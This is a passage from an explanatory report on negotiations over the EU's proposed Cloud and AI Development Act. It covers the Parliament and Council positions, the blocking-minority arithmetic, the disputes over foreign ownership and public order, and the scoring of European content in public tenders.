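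If the confidential tenders are a guide, higher prices alone would seldom justify the exception for disproportionate cost, because a buyer would struggle to call paying 12% more disproportionate. The cost of moving is a better argument, although the proposal does not specify whether it counts. At the Commission's rate of about €500 a day, moving the heavily used application would cost around €110,000, or 5% of its yearly bill. A small application could cost €50,000 to move, which might be more than the body pays for it in several years. If moving costs count, the exception could become routine for small tools while large systems had to change provider. That would be reasonable where the small tools hold nothing sensitive, but even a small database can hold sensitive data, such as the names of police informants.

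## What Parliament and the member states want to change

### Where the procedure stands

In early December 2026 the proposal was still at its first reading. Parliament's rapporteurs, the members who prepare its position, had finished their draft by 24 November, several days late, according to heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026). Other members can now table amendments, and the political groups will look for compromises before a committee and then the full Parliament vote, which normally takes months. The draft shows what the rapporteurs want, but Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

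In the Council, national officials go through a proposal article by article, mostly behind closed doors, until ministers can agree on a common position.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Council conclusions asking for common criteria** | 5 December 2025 | Adopted, not binding, older than the proposal |
| **Parliament's resolution on technological sovereignty** | 22 January 2026 | Adopted, not binding, older than the proposal |
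| **The Commission's proposal** | 3 June 2026 | Under negotiation |
| **The rapporteurs' draft** | November 2026 | Draft, open to amendment |

The first Chips Act, which has the same two legal bases, gives a rough idea of the timetable. The Commission proposed it in February 2022. Ministers agreed on their position after about ten months, Parliament's committee voted in the twelfth month, and the law entered into force after 19 months. At that pace, ministers would agree on their position on the cloud proposal in March 2027, the committee would vote in May, and the law would enter into force in January 2028. But the Chips Act involved no comparable dispute over foreign ownership, so the cloud proposal could easily take longer.

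The treaty articles behind the proposal also require Parliament and the Council to consult the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other organised groups. The committee began drafting its opinion after the proposal appeared and involved a youth organisation, ESDN Youth, in the work. The Commission must consult the European Data Protection Supervisor on proposals that affect personal data protection. Legislators can ignore the advice of both bodies.

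### The political groups in Parliament

The resolution of January 2026 is the clearest evidence of what the groups want. It began as a report by Sarah Knafo, a French member of the far-right group Europe of Sovereign Nations. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Knafo wanted, in her draft, EUCS, the planned EU cloud certificate, to reflect France's scheme. That would have brought back the ownership limits other governments had resisted.

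The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe and the Greens then replaced almost all of Knafo's draft with their own text. The Industry Committee adopted the new version in June 2025 by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty*. The full Parliament later adopted it by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. Agence Europe reported that Knafo also voted in favour.

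In its resolution on technological sovereignty, Parliament asked the Commission for an ambitious Cloud and AI Development Act, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. The Commission acknowledged a "strong call" for technological sovereignty in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026). Parliament therefore starts closer to the critics who find the proposal weak than to those who find it discriminatory.

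That support may shrink once members vote on binding rules. A member could support the resolution without deciding whether an American-owned company may host a hospital's records, or how much more a town should pay to avoid using one. Members also sometimes vote with their country instead of their political group, so a liberal from Ireland may see the ownership rule differently from a liberal from France.

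The EPP's choice will probably matter most. The four groups have about 450 of Parliament's 720 seats, but only about 265 without the EPP. The EPP can also find a majority with the parties to its right, as it did in November 2025 to cut companies' sustainability duties. Its usual partners would struggle to outvote it if it wanted looser rules for American providers. For stricter rules, it might find allies on both sides, since Knafo's draft shows that some of the far right also favours ownership limits.

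### The governments in the Council

In 2022, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland and the Netherlands objected to ownership conditions in EUCS and asked for a political debate, which is now taking place. Their other concerns, about cost, choice and trading partners, apply equally to level 3.

Two of the five have since become more worried about American suppliers. The Dutch government blocked the sale of Solvinity to an American company in May 2026, and Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft's office software in 2025. Both governments may still oppose EU ownership rules because they want to make such choices themselves, but their earlier objections are not a reliable guide to how they will vote.

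The five could not stop the law by themselves. To pass, it needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it on population grounds takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The five represent about 9%. Adding Germany would bring them to about 28%, and adding Poland as well would bring them to about 36%, just enough to block the law.

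The same rule would apply if France wanted to block a text it considered too weak. It has about 15% of the EU's population, so it would need at least three other governments representing another 20% between them.

France and Germany also have industrial interests that some stricter rules could harm. The French state part-owns Thales, the parent company of S3NS, and Germany's SAP owns Delos. Both services run American software and would lose their chance at level 3 if legislators extended the level 4 software rule to that level. The two governments could therefore favour European ownership while resisting a requirement for European software, though neither has declared this position.

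Ireland, one of the five, has chaired the Council's negotiations since July 2026. Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and Greece, also one of the five, in July. The institutions hope to finish the negotiations during Greece's term. The chair is supposed to be neutral, but it decides which compromises to put to the other governments and negotiates with Parliament on their behalf.

### Which changes would help which critics

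The requests in the table come from organisations outside Parliament and the Council, not from the rapporteurs' draft amendments. They show what legislators would have to change to satisfy each camp. "Looser" means closer to what critics who find the proposal discriminatory want, and "stricter" means closer to what those who find it weak want.

| Provision | Commission's text | Requested change | Direction |
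|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership (Annex II)** | No foreign control at levels 3 and 4, with one exception at level 3 | Use technical security criteria instead (CCIA) | Looser |
| **Subcontractors (Annex II)** | Only companies with a direct contract count | Close the gap for indirect suppliers (CISPE) | Stricter |
| **Public order (Article 29)** | Higher levels only for public order activities | Drop the condition or define it broadly (Warso and Irion) | Stricter |
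| **Other public bodies (Article 30)** | Level 1 | Let them require higher levels (Warso and Irion) | Stricter |
| **Associated countries (Article 18)** | The Commission decides, after a vote by national representatives | Add a public consultation and a published assessment (Warso and Irion) | Stricter |

The ownership rule matters more than anything else in the table. If legislators kept the ban on foreign control at level 4 but let foreign-owned providers reach level 3 with safeguards, the share of public use cases reserved for European-controlled providers would fall from 10% to 1%, on the Commission's estimates. The value of those reserved use cases would fall from about €4.5 billion to €450 million a year, assuming, as the Commission does, that the average use case costs the same at every level.

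A wider public order test would have the opposite effect, though probably a smaller one. If one in ten of the use cases now expected at level 1 moved to level 3, the reserved share would rise from 10% to 17%, worth about €7.7 billion a year. But a definition of public order would not necessarily widen the test. Legislators could limit it to activities whose failure would endanger lives or the functioning of the state, which CCIA's members would like more than Warso and Irion would.

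The two camps also disagree about associated countries. Bitkom wants openness to "trusted partners", which would favour easier approval, for instance by dropping the condition that a country open its own public contracts to EU providers. A published assessment would make it harder to grant approval as a political favour, but it would also make it easier for a country that met the conditions to show that the Commission had refused it without good reason.

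#### The weight of European content

Legislators could set the maximum number of points for European content in Article 32. A recital suggests 15 points out of 120, but they could choose a lower or higher number. As the number of points rises, the effect on prices grows much faster.

Suppose again that price is worth 50 points, a bid twice the cheapest price gets 25, and two bidders are equal on quality. The table shows how much more a bidder with every point for European content could charge than a rival with none and still tie.

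| Maximum for European content (out of 120) | Extra price it could offset |
|---|---|
| **5 points** | 11% |
| **15 points** | 43% |
| **30 points** | 150% |

A maximum of 5 points would mainly decide close contests. With a maximum of 30, a town could pay more than double for a service of the same quality, which would hardly meet the article's requirement that the criterion be "ancillary". A low maximum would therefore help the foreign critics, but they could still object under the WTO procurement agreement.

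#### Open source and data centres

Two other requests would make the proposal stricter without changing the assurance levels. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, an overview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, argues that the plans could still let American companies in and that open source needs more binding rules. For open source, that would mean replacing the duty in Article 41 to "encourage" it with a duty on buyers, such as having to justify choosing proprietary software.

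Connect Europe (2026), the association of large European telecom operators, also wants authorities to consider a project's value for resilience and technological sovereignty, as well as its sustainability, when they choose strategic data centre projects under Article 14. This wording would give authorities a reason to prefer a European project when grid connections are scarce, though the association does not ask for a ban on foreign owners.

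It also wants faster permits outside the special acceleration zones, because it fears that a few large companies will crowd out smaller ones inside them. Its members would benefit, since they often run smaller sites spread across their networks. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that can commit billions at once is better placed to claim land and power in a new zone.

### Reach into the private sector

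Article 31 would let the Commission make private companies in critical sectors assess their dependence. Legislators could remove this power, limit it to named sectors, or make the assessments compulsory from the start. Removing it would reassure companies that want to keep their American suppliers. Compulsory assessments would only modestly help critics who find the law weak, unless companies also had to act on the results.

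Connect Europe lists indirect effects on private companies among its six main concerns because its members, telecom operators in a critical sector, could one day have to reassess the clouds that run their networks and billing. Some of them also sell cloud services, including Orange, which owns part of Bleu. They want the law to create "real market opportunities for European providers", but have reason to avoid the same restrictions when they buy cloud services themselves. That may be why the association asks for sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". Most governments could accept that phrase without agreeing on who may own a level 3 provider.
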